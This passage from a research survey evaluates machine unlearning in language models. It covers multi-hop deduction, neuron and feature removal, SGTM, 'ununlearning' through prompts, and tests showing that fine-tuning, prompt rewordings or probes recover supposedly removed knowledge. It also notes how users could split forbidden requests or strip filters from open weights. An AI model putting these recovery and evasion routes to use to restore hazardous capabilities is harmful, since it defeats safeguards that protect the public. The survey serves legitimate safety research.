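Qwen's score of 0.883 with the minimum cut could therefore mean that the method broke every path to 88 of the 100 targets and left the paths to the other 12 largely intact, or that every target still has at least one intact path. Gemma's 0.999 is more informative because, with about 28 paths per target, no more than about three or four targets could still have an intact path.

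The paper's definition of deep unlearning is stricter than its score, which is an average over paths. The definition requires the model's confidence in the target and in every path under consideration to fall below a threshold. The share of targets that meet this condition would be easier to interpret than the average.

A model that no longer works may also get a high forgetting score, because a model that answers every question wrongly has broken every path by which a removed fact could be deduced. When gradient ascent removed all the supporting facts from Gemma, the forgetting score was a perfect 1.000, but the model's scores for nearby knowledge and reasoning both fell to zero.

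The score also covers only paths in the reference graph, which contains 4,122 facts from the text of the seven novels. Gemma and Qwen may have learned other facts from films, reviews or fan sites, and paths through those facts would not count. The minimum cut can deliberately block only the paths that the search found. The search found 1,376 usable paths for Gemma, about half as many as the reference graph contains, and 2,618 for Qwen. This may help explain why the cut worked less well on Gemma.

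Results also worsened with more targets. Averaged over the five methods, Qwen's forgetting score with the minimum cut was 0.991 for 50 targets, 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have found a smaller share of the paths to the additional targets. A developer who wants to remove a whole field of knowledge would have far more than 200 targets.

### Questions that depend on the removed fact

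Other benchmarks use questions that a model should be able to answer only if it still has the removed fact, rather than checking whether retained facts imply that fact. For example, if a model has forgotten that someone was a citizen of France, it should not be able to name the continent of that person's country of citizenship. Researchers call this a two-hop question because the answer requires two linked facts.

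*Breaking Chains* (2024), an early study of such questions, found that unlearning methods struggled to remove the answers when they removed one of the intermediate facts. It also raised the still difficult question of how many links away from the target a developer should continue to unlearn if all knowledge is connected through such links.

In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) generated several kinds of questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database. Some ask for the removed fact directly or in different words. Others reverse it, for example by asking which country has a given city as its capital instead of asking for the country's capital. The rest require linking two or three facts. The researchers used only the direct questions for unlearning and kept the others for testing. The table gives results for Mistral-7B. A score of 0 means the model's answers contained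 the correct answers in full, and 1 means they had no overlap with them.

| Method | Direct | Reversed | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.322 | 0.778 |
| NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.998 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 |

After gradient ascent, the model could answer almost no direct questions, but it did slightly better on reversed ones than before. NEDS, the method Dahal and colleagues propose, also left many reversed questions answerable. An evaluator who asked each question in only one direction would have missed this.

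The near-perfect scores on multi-step questions overstate the effect of unlearning. Mistral already scored 0.582 before unlearning because it failed to give much of the correct answers. On Llama-3-8B, which had answered most of these questions correctly before unlearning, NPO scored only 0.406, compared with 0.635 on direct questions.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, went beyond simple chains of facts and built questions with six logical structures. Some questions require the model to rule out alternatives until one is left, recognise that two names refer to the same thing, or reason backwards from a consequence that did not occur. For each structure, they measured the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removed. They call this forget quality, but Maini and colleagues used the same name for an unrelated measure in their work on fictional authors.

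The results varied widely between structures. On Llama-3.1-8B, the task vector method had a forget quality of 63.5% for chains of facts but only 27.6% for backward reasoning. Gradient ascent on the same model scored 72.0% for direct questions and 33.3% for questions that require ruling out alternatives. Another method, PALU, showed the reverse, with 21.0% and 78.6%. No single type of question is therefore the hardest for every method, and an evaluator who uses only one type can easily pick one on which a method does well.

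A model can answer such a question correctly without still having the removed fact. There are only a few continents, so a model might guess the right one from a person's name. Comparing accuracy before and after unlearning only partly corrects for this, because a model that has forgotten the fact would still guess correctly some of the time.

The benchmark also includes three published methods for recovering removed knowledge. They often recovered answers to multi-step questions more easily than answers to direct questions. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, one method recovered 56% of the multi-step answers and 42% of the direct ones. No unlearning method did well on forgetting, resistance to recovery and general reasoning at once. On one set of facts, PALU scored 93% for forgetting and 87% for resistance, but the model kept only half of its reasoning performance. RMU, which Li and colleagues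 developed for hazardous knowledge, preserved 99% of that performance but removed little of the target knowledge and did not resist recovery well.

### Who combines the facts

In the experiments by Wu, Wei and Wang and their colleagues, an evaluator outside the model works out what follows from the retained facts. In the benchmarks with linked questions, the model must combine the facts itself, and language models often fail at this even when they can recall every fact involved. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier research in which models retrieved the right intermediate fact but did not use it in later layers.

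*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models can do poorly on a very simple version of the task. The question gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked when one of those other people was born. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got at most about half of the answers right, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts.

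*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models could not combine two invented facts learned through fine-tuning unless they wrote out their reasoning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The models that Wu and colleagues trained on invented families might therefore have been unable to make many of the deductions themselves. The unlearning methods are still inadequate, because an adversary could ask for each fact separately and make the deduction. But a wrong answer to a question with several steps may reflect poor reasoning rather than successful removal.

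Larger models are better at combining facts internally. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, models had to answer without writing out any steps. One question asked which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them another way to reconstruct a removed fact. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning for these models as preventing reconstruction in both the written reasoning and the final answer. As models become better at reasoning, they may deduce more from the same retained facts. More generally, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that several models together can do things that none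 of them can do alone.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to hazardous abilities. The experiments used family relationships, novels and encyclopedic facts, where the conclusion is usually obvious from the premises. Making a weapon takes skill and equipment as well as facts, and someone who has all the relevant facts may lack the rest, so recomposition may be much harder than in the Ross family. But it may also be harder to prevent, because nobody has a set of rules covering every combination of knowledge that could produce a dangerous ability.

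## Whether a capability has countable parts in the weights

A developer can list every weight in a language model, just as a scanner can find every gadget in a compiled program, but the list does not show which weights give the model a particular ability, such as writing code or answering questions about viruses. Researchers have tried dividing models into more meaningful parts, including neurons, learned features and small sets of directions in the weights. Removing such parts can weaken an ability considerably, but nobody can yet count the parts of an ability in an ordinary model and check that all of them are gone. The prospects are better for models whose developers plan for removal before training.

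### Why a neuron is not an instruction

A security researcher can work out a gadget's effect from its bytes because the processor's manual specifies what each instruction does. There is no such manual for neurons. A neuron multiplies numbers from earlier in the network by weights, adds the products and passes on a result called its activation. How that activation affects the model's answer depends on the weights of later layers and the activations of other neurons.

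In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) give two reasons why an ability rarely corresponds to a single component. A neuron may contribute to several unrelated abilities (polysemanticity), and an ability may depend on many neurons in different layers (distributed representation).

Two topics can share the same two neurons, with activations x and y. Suppose a text about viruses produces x = 1 and y = 1, and a text about cooking produces x = 1 and y = −1. Later layers can then recognise viruses by a high value of x + y and cooking by a high value of x − y. If a developer deletes the first neuron, x becomes 0 and both signals fall from 2 to 1. The model has lost half of these neurons but can still recognise both topics.

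To remove only the virus signal, the developer has to subtract the average of x and y from each neuron's activation. The virus text then produces two zeros, while the cooking text still produces 1 and −1. The removable part is a direction, meaning a fixed combination of activations, and it belongs to neither neuron alone.

Removing one topic leaves the other intact only because their two directions are at right angles. Research on superposition suggests that models represent more features than they have dimensions. If a third topic used the same two neurons, the three directions could not all be at right angles to each other, and removing one would weaken at least one of the others.

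It is unclear whether to count neurons, directions or something else. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, worked with whole layers because the field had not settled on a better unit, though they thought layers were probably too coarse. Several methods estimate where a model stores a fact, but there is no known correct answer to check them against. As Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA*, comparing two such methods shows only whether they agree.

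### Pruning neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, treated neurons as the parts and tried to remove the ability to write code. They ran each model on code and on general text, then scored every neuron:

score = importance for code ÷ (importance for general text + a small constant)

They usually measured importance as the neuron's average activation, ignoring the sign. They deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores and repeated this until no neurons were left. They recalculated partly because a backup part of the model often takes over when another part is gone.

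In the largest model tested from Meta's OPT family, with 6.7 billion parameters, pruning could reduce accuracy at predicting code by about 80% while reducing accuracy on general text by about 20%. When the loss on general text was limited to 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. Coding and general language ability are therefore partly separable at the level of neurons. But the loss grew fairly steadily as more neurons were removed, with no sign of a small group whose removal eliminated coding ability.

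The results also depended on which kind of neuron was pruned. Feed-forward neurons process each token separately, while attention neurons help move information between tokens. In a smaller OPT model, pruning feed-forward neurons produced a gap of up to 59.6 percentage points between the losses on code and on general text, compared with only 28.4 for attention neurons. In a Pythia model of similar size, the two kinds gave almost the same result.

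A neuron's score also depends on the comparison text. Pochinkov and Schoots found it harder to separate Python from other programming languages than to separate code from general text, presumably because Python shares more neurons with other programming languages than code does with general text. A neuron may therefore count as a Python neuron in one comparison but not in another, even though its weights haven't changed.

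An average over general text can also hide damage to particular skills. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) notes that the effect of pruning-based unlearning on a model's overall capabilities remains unknown.

### Removing learned features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. These features may be easier to interpret than neurons, and many correspond to recognisable topics, so the dictionary looks like a promising inventory of units to count.

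However, researchers choose the size of the dictionary. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used one with about 16,000 features for a single layer of a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters. They suggest that a larger dictionary might contain more specific features. The number of biology features therefore depends partly on how researchers built the dictionary, whereas the number of gadgets depends only on the program once someone has defined a gadget.

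Farrell and colleagues tried to remove the knowledge behind the WMDP biology questions. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. One Gemma model answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly in the usual order, but only 172 in every order.

The first feature tested was active in text about evolution, natural selection and mutations. Setting it to zero is the closest equivalent to deleting a part, but this had no noticeable effect on the test question, and the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 99%. The answer changed only when the feature was set to a strongly negative value whenever it became active. At about −20, the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 99%. This intervention adds a strong opposing signal instead of removing something, and it made the model confident in a wrong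 answer rather than unsure of the right one.

Changing 10 to 20 features at once blocked a significant share of the biology answers. At a similar level of unlearning, this method damaged answers about history, geography, computer science and human ageing more than RMU did, but it seemed to disturb prediction of ordinary web text less.

Farrell and colleagues also checked whether the features' own directions mattered. They still used the features to detect biology text, but pushed the activations in random directions rather than the features' own. This worked much less well in one Gemma model but about as well as before in the other, where the features may have served mainly to detect biology text and trigger a disruption. Both models' weights were unchanged and still contained the knowledge, so anyone who had them could run the model without the intervention.

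*CRISP* (2025) addresses that last problem by training the model itself to suppress the chosen features. This makes the change permanent unless someone retrains the model, but the method still assumes that the features belong to one topic. According to *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which concerns image generators, sparse autoencoders often use the same feature for concepts that tend to occur together. Suppressing that feature to remove one concept can then harm another that the developer wanted to keep.

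### Removing a low-rank subspace

Fu and colleagues looked for directions in the weights instead of components. The weights between two layers form a table of numbers called a matrix. A low-rank change alters the matrix along only a few directions, so it takes far fewer numbers to describe. For example, a rank-2 change to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix needs 4,000 numbers instead of a million.

They trained rank-2 changes throughout Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, so that the model would be equally likely to choose right and wrong answers on one task. The training also penalised changes to how the model processed ordinary text. The table shows the results for five abilities. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

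| Ability removed | Fall in accuracy | Perplexity (11.1 before) | Average score on 24 tasks (0.50 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.20 | 11.2 | 0.49 |
| Common sense | 0.21 | 11.2 | 0.47 |
| Identifying the indirect object | 0.43 | 11.2 | 0.49 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.28 | 11.1 | 0.50 |
| Analogical reasoning | 0.20 | 11.1 | 0.48 |

The collateral loss was small. For comparison, Fu and colleagues used eight existing methods to pick the ten most important components for each ability, then corrupted those components with noise. When causal tracing picked the components, accuracy at identifying indirect objects fell by 0.38, but perplexity rose to 104 and the average score fell to 0.04. The comparison is somewhat unfair because several of the eight methods are meant for finding components, not removing them. Still, it suggests that damaging whole components is a crude way to remove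 an ability.

However, the drops in accuracy are modest. Fu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model preferred it to one wrong alternative, so guessing would score 0.50. A model that fell from 0.90 to 0.70 would still be well above chance.

Fu and colleagues conclude that two dimensions are enough to disable most of the abilities, but their comparison of ranks makes it hard to treat two as the size of an ability. For common sense, accuracy fell by 0.21 at rank 2 but by only 0.03 at ranks 1, 4 and 8. A change of rank 4 can do everything a change of rank 2 can, so the weaker result at rank 4 must come from the training and not from the structure of the ability. They acknowledge that the two dimensions may be neither unique nor minimal. The method finds a small change that disrupts the model's choice of answers, and this change may be much smaller than whatever produces the right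 answers.

### Parts that take over from each other

Counting parts by deleting them one at a time assumes the rest of the model works as before. McGrath and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They replaced one layer's output with the output the same layer had produced for a different prompt, then measured how the contributions of later layers changed.

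Removing a layer should reduce support for the model's preferred answer by at least the layer's own direct contribution, unless later layers adjust. McGrath and colleagues found a smaller reduction for most layers. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the probability of the preferred answer lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost support.

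If a layer contributes 10 units of support for the right answer and other layers make up for 7 of them when it is deleted, the net loss is only 3. A deletion test would therefore rank this layer below one that contributes 4 units and has no backup. If two layers can each fully replace the other, deleting either one has no effect, so the separate effects add up to zero even though deleting both destroys the ability.

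Duplicate gadgets cause a similar problem in software, but a scanner can list them in advance, whereas a backup layer's role may become apparent only after another layer is removed. The backup layer needs no further training to take over, because the adjustment happens while the model processes the same prompt. McGrath and colleagues do not know why models develop this ability. One earlier explanation was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but their model had been trained without it.

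Further training can also move a concept into different neurons. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small models to label names of people, places and organisations. They ranked the neurons by how strongly their activations distinguished place names from other words, and deleted the top half. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, the score for labelling all kinds of names fell from 0.937 to 0.034 out of 1. Retraining for two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915.

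Lo and colleagues then ranked the neurons again and found that the concept of place names had moved from later layers to earlier ones. It had often moved into neurons that previously represented something similar, and these now represented a mixture of the two concepts. An inventory made before the deletion would therefore have been useless for locating the concept afterwards, even though it correctly listed the neurons that were removed.

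The retraining used labelled examples of the same task, so the experiment does not prove that the remaining neurons already contained the concept. The ranking also may not have found the most important neurons. In another small model, DistilGPT2, deleting a random half of the neurons hurt performance more than deleting the half that ranked highest for place names.

### Erasure and suppression

A method erases knowledge if the weights no longer contain it afterward, and only suppresses it if the weights still contain it but the model does not use it in its answers. A test score does not show the difference, so several recent studies have compared models' outputs with their internal activity.

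Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) did this in *Erased, but Not Gone* for image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain many times. They made a classifier forget one of ten kinds of object and compared it with ten classifiers that had never been trained on that kind. The similarity score in the table compares the models' internal representations of images of the forgotten kind, and its maximum is 1.

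| Model | Accuracy on removed class | Accuracy on other classes | Similarity to retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.35% | 0.580 |
| Another retrained model | 0% | 98.74% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 98.98% | 0.517 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.87% | 0.087 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.39% | 0.603 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.36% | 0.627 |

All four unlearning methods look completely successful when judged by accuracy. Internally, though, the models they produced were far less similar to retrained models than separately retrained models were to each other, and SCRUB's model was less similar to the retrained ones than the original had been. Yong and colleagues found that models with such mismatches risked regaining the removed class through further training.

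They also proved that two models can give identical outputs while representing their inputs differently. For example, doubling every activation in the last hidden layer and halving the weights that the next layer applies to them leaves the outputs unchanged. Accuracy alone therefore cannot establish that two models match internally. But an internal difference is not necessarily leftover knowledge, since doubling the activations does not add or remove knowledge. Amnesiac's very low similarity could come from either new damage or old knowledge.

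For language models, retraining is usually too expensive, so researchers look for traces of the removed knowledge instead. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tried to remove knowledge of particular people and things from nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how often a model still named the subject and how much probability it gave the name early in its reply. They classified the result as true erasure if both were low, and as obfuscation if the model rarely gave the name but the early probability was high.

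By this standard, four models had erased the knowledge, three had obfuscated it and two were unstable because they still gave the name too often. Two Llama models that never gave the name show why the second measurement matters. The trace was 0.066 in the model with 8 billion parameters and 3.06 in the one with 3 billion, and anything above 1 counted as obfuscation. Mahmood and colleagues write that standard models achieve true erasure at every size, but the smaller Llama model contradicts this. "True erasure" is also too strong a term, because the trace is calculated from output probabilities and could miss knowledge that does not affect them.

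In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on the WMDP biology questions. They varied the wording of the prompts and, like Li and colleagues, used simple classifiers called linear probes to look for the right answers in the models' activations. One method, ELM, had reduced a model's accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%. One change to the prompts brought it back to 57.3%, and the probes could then find the answers too, so ELM had evidently suppressed much of the knowledge.

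None of the rewordings substantially raised the RMU model's accuracy, the probes found no meaningful information, and the model kept most of its general ability. Representation rerouting also withstood the rewordings, with little loss of general ability. Four other methods, including TAR, withstood them too, but their models had lost general ability, which may explain part of the resistance.

Passing these tests doesn't prove that a capability was erased, though. A linear probe can find only information that a weighted sum of activations reveals. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* and the tests by Che and colleagues showed that someone who can change a model's weights or internal activity can recover much of what RMU and representation rerouting hide.

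### Knowledge planted in known weights

To know which weights held the knowledge, Boglioni and colleagues chose the weights themselves. They randomly selected 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset of made-up personal details, divided them into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights. When a model trained on text about someone in a group, only that group's weights could change. The researchers then tried to remove the details of people in three of the groups using existing unlearning methods, and checked which weights the methods changed.

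Precision here is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the three groups would score higher for relevant changes than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in a model with a billion parameters, the best existing method, SimNPO, reached only 0.515, even though it stopped the model from giving most of the addresses. A method can therefore produce good test results while barely distinguishing the weights that hold the knowledge from the others.

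Boglioni and colleagues also tested a simple method for which they specified where it should search. It reached a precision of 0.915, removed the addresses about as well as SimNPO and harmed the model's general performance less. When they then fine-tuned the models on other people's details, the model treated with this method leaked the fewest of the removed addresses. For numerical details such as phone numbers, however, the SimNPO model resisted equally well, so precision is not always necessary.

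An ordinary model probably does not store facts in a random scatter of individual weights, and existing methods might find naturally stored knowledge more easily. *CLUE* (2025) gives some evidence that looking for it is worthwhile. It reports that methods which first locate the relevant parts preserve more general ability than methods which fine-tune without locating them. But changing fewer weights may limit the damage even if those weights are not where the knowledge is.

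### Training a model to have a removable part

A developer who controls the training can decide in advance which weights should hold an ability. After each batch of text, training calculates a gradient, which specifies how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, so that text on a chosen topic changes only the weights reserved for it. The developer deletes those weights after training.

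*Gradient Routing* (2024) tested this on a 28-million-parameter model by adding neurons for the unwanted material and deleting them afterwards. Data filtering still held up best against retraining. After a correction for lost general performance, gradient routing was about as robust as RMU, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each of the model's 16 blocks, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. This is roughly 2% of a block's weights. The training then depended on how a classifier had labelled each article:

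| Training text | Reserved weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | In use, and adjusted | In use, but not adjusted |
| A random 10% of the other articles | Set to zero | In use, and adjusted |
| The remaining 90% | In use, and adjusted | In use, and adjusted |

Training on the second group makes the model work without the reserved weights, so that deleting them does little harm. The third group contains articles whose labels the developer does not fully trust. For example, an article about medicine may contain a lot of biology.

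Data filtering cannot do anything about biology that the classifier misses. SGTM partly can, because the reserved weights come to specialise in biology and then also absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled biology. Shilov and colleagues studied this effect in smaller models that read children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one experiment, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens:

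leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. SGTM's leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If this continues in much larger models, a developer would not need a complete list of dangerous documents, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a reliable count. But the models trained with SGTM were somewhat worse at English than those trained on filtered data.

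Shilov and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia to compare SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model, and it retained more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered one. SGTM needed about 5% or 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

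They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other text until each predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens. The SGTM model needed about two-thirds of that amount to catch up, while the model treated with RMU needed only about a tenth. SGTM's result looks much more like learning the subject again than uncovering hidden knowledge. SGTM resists relearning about as well as data filtering does, and part of its early advantage may come from its slightly lower general performance.

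This is good evidence that a capability can have a removable part. It also shows that the share of weights deleted is a poor measure of how much capability was removed. Shilov and colleagues deleted about 2% of the weights in each block, and the model had to relearn most of the subject. Lo and colleagues deleted half of the neurons in DistilBERT, and its performance nearly recovered after two passes through the data.

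However, the evidence comes from very small models. Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with anything dangerous, and they expect that someone could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. The main limitation is that the developer has to choose the topic before training begins, so SGTM can't be used to inventory the capabilities of models that already exist.

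This kind of training can make later unlearning less harmful, even if the reserved weights are not deleted. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six models on the same Wikipedia text, varying the share of training steps that used SGTM from 0% to 100%. Models trained with more SGTM steps had representations of biology that were more distinct from those of other subjects. The researchers left the reserved weights in place and applied three ordinary unlearning methods to each model.

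Under two of the methods, one of them RMU, the models with the most distinct representations had about a quarter of the ordinary model's collateral damage for the same loss of biology. Under the third, the ordinary model's damage was only about 1.3 times as large, and the difference may be noise. SGTM may also have changed other properties of the models, so the experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of overlap between subjects. But the training text and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so a result from one model may be a poor guide to how cleanly the same method would remove the same subject from another.

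## Restoring removed knowledge through context or further training

Attackers chain gadgets because memory protection stops them from running their own code. A complete list of the instructions already in memory would therefore, in principle, show the limits of what an attack can do. A language model has no such protection. Users routinely give it new material, which it processes like any other text, and someone with the weights can add knowledge permanently by training the model further. So even a perfect inventory of what remains in a model would not show the limits of what the model can do.

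Supplied facts can also undo deep unlearning, which requires that the target fact k does not follow from the retained facts K \ U. If a user supplies further facts C, the condition becomes

k ∉ Ω((K \ U) ∪ C, R)

where Ω is again the deductive closure and R the rules. The developer chooses U, but the user chooses C. In the Ross example, if the developer removes the target and the fact about Wyatt's father, a user who names the father in the prompt makes the target deducible again, because the model still has the fact about Camila's husband. No choice of U can prevent this for every C, since C may contain k itself.

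### The ununlearning argument

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the return of removed knowledge through the prompt "ununlearning". Their paper, *UnUnlearning*, covers unlearning that developers use to stop a model from doing something, such as helping to develop a biological weapon. It does not cover unlearning for privacy, which aims to erase the influence of someone's data.

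The argument starts from the best possible case, a model that never trained on the forbidden material, which is what exact unlearning aims to produce. If such a model can still perform the forbidden task, approximate unlearning is unlikely to prevent this.

The next premise is that permitted and forbidden knowledge share parts. Shumailov and colleagues call basic facts axioms and the concepts built from them theorems. Their example has six axioms: ears, eyes, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. If a developer forbids all reasoning about tigers and removes the concept perfectly, the six axioms remain because cats and zebras depend on them. Removing "big" and "striped" as well would damage the model's reasoning about zebras. A developer faces the same problem in chemistry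 when a model should answer school essay questions but not help make a bomb.

The last premise is in-context learning, the ability of a language model to do a new task from a description in the prompt. A user can write that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can then apply what it knows about cats, size and stripes. If M is the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning and X̂ the forbidden questions, then for a suitable prompt

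M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

The unlearned model then answers roughly as the original did.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers still need content filtering, which checks questions and answers while the model is in use and blocks attempts to reintroduce removed knowledge. They do not expect filters to catch everything, because whether a question is harmful depends on its context, and a user may be able to split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. They also consider teaching the model that certain knowledge is off limits, but the developer would have to foresee the harmful uses, and a malicious user could learn from a refusal which recipes are dangerous.

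The paper contains no experiments, so the strength of its argument depends on how well a given model learns from prompts. The paper concedes that a description alone is not always enough. Its remedy mainly helps developers who run the model themselves, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can delete the filter.

### How much the model adds to supplied text

O'Brien and colleagues tested the argument on their filtered models, which come close to the best case. They generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract, as Shumailov and colleagues would predict.

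By contrast, circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, made models resist answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. It also worked on filtered models. Further training can therefore make a model that never learned a subject safer against supplied text by impairing its use of that text. However, none of the defences held when the researchers first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

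Supplied text may matter less than these results suggest. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can connect a model to a search tool could also use the search tool directly, in which case the model would give them little extra help.

This reply is convincing when the supplied text contains the answer. That was true of the 1,000 questions, because the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand. A high score on them shows that a model can read a passage, but not that the model gives anyone an ability they lacked.

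The reply is weaker when the model contributes more than the user does. In the tiger example, the user supplies one sentence and the model supplies everything it knows about cats. Similarly, a novice may have technical articles but be unable to follow them. A model that explains, compares and applies them could help greatly, even if every dangerous fact came from the user. To settle this, researchers would have to compare what people can do with the text and the model to what they can do with the text alone. Neither paper reports such a comparison.

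Some researchers want a model to use supplied facts after unlearning. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) gives the example of a fictional author who grew up in Karachi. After ordinary unlearning with NPO, the model answered that she grew up in Tokyo, and after RMU it produced nonsense. With a method that preserves the use of context, it answered correctly. O'Brien and colleagues see a similar benefit for companies that keep their weights private, which could train a model without dual-use knowledge and give only trusted users access to a database containing it. The developer therefore has to decide before testing, based on the purpose of the removal, whether using supplied text counts as a failure.

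### Testing whether knowledge was hidden or removed

Someone who can change a model's weights can teach it almost any subject again, so relearning alone does not show that unlearning failed. It is hard to distinguish knowledge that was still in the weights from knowledge that the new training supplied.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test for this. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a method has really removed this fact, the resulting weights should not depend on it. They should be no different, apart from random variation in training, than if the true year had been 1949. Formally,

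I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ is the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning and Y the correct answer. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They collected facts that reveal almost nothing about each other, made a model unlearn all of them, retrained it on some and tested it on the rest. The retraining could not teach the model the facts in the test. If it nevertheless answered well, the knowledge must have been in the weights all along. They summarised the result as follows:

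recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after retraining

The unlearning methods tested were RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set) and training on wrong answers, mostly using a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. For knowledge from the model's main training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the model had lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material during unlearning.

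The recovery rate gives some credit for guessing because the questions have four options. For example, if the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model recovered to 70.4%. Subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both scores would give a recovery rate of (70.4 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25), or about 83%. Either way, most of the knowledge was hidden rather than removed.

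The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model through fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing alone could produce a rate of nearly 30%, so those two methods may have removed almost all of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the change easier to reverse. Tests such as TOFU, which uses fine-tuning to teach a model about fictional authors, may therefore exaggerate how well unlearning works on knowledge from the main training.

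The test does not suit skills such as programming, which researchers cannot easily divide into unrelated facts. A low recovery rate also does not prove removal, because a method might hide each fact in a different way. To examine this, Deeb and Roger built a model that concealed some people's birthdays but still gave other people's. Its accuracy on the concealed birthdays was 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

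*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares unlearning with ordinary refusal training. The experiments used Zephyr-7B, which answered 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly before any intervention. The table shows its accuracy after each intervention and again after a very small amount of fine-tuning.

| Intervention | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Share of the loss recovered |
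|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 94% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 51% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% | 81% |

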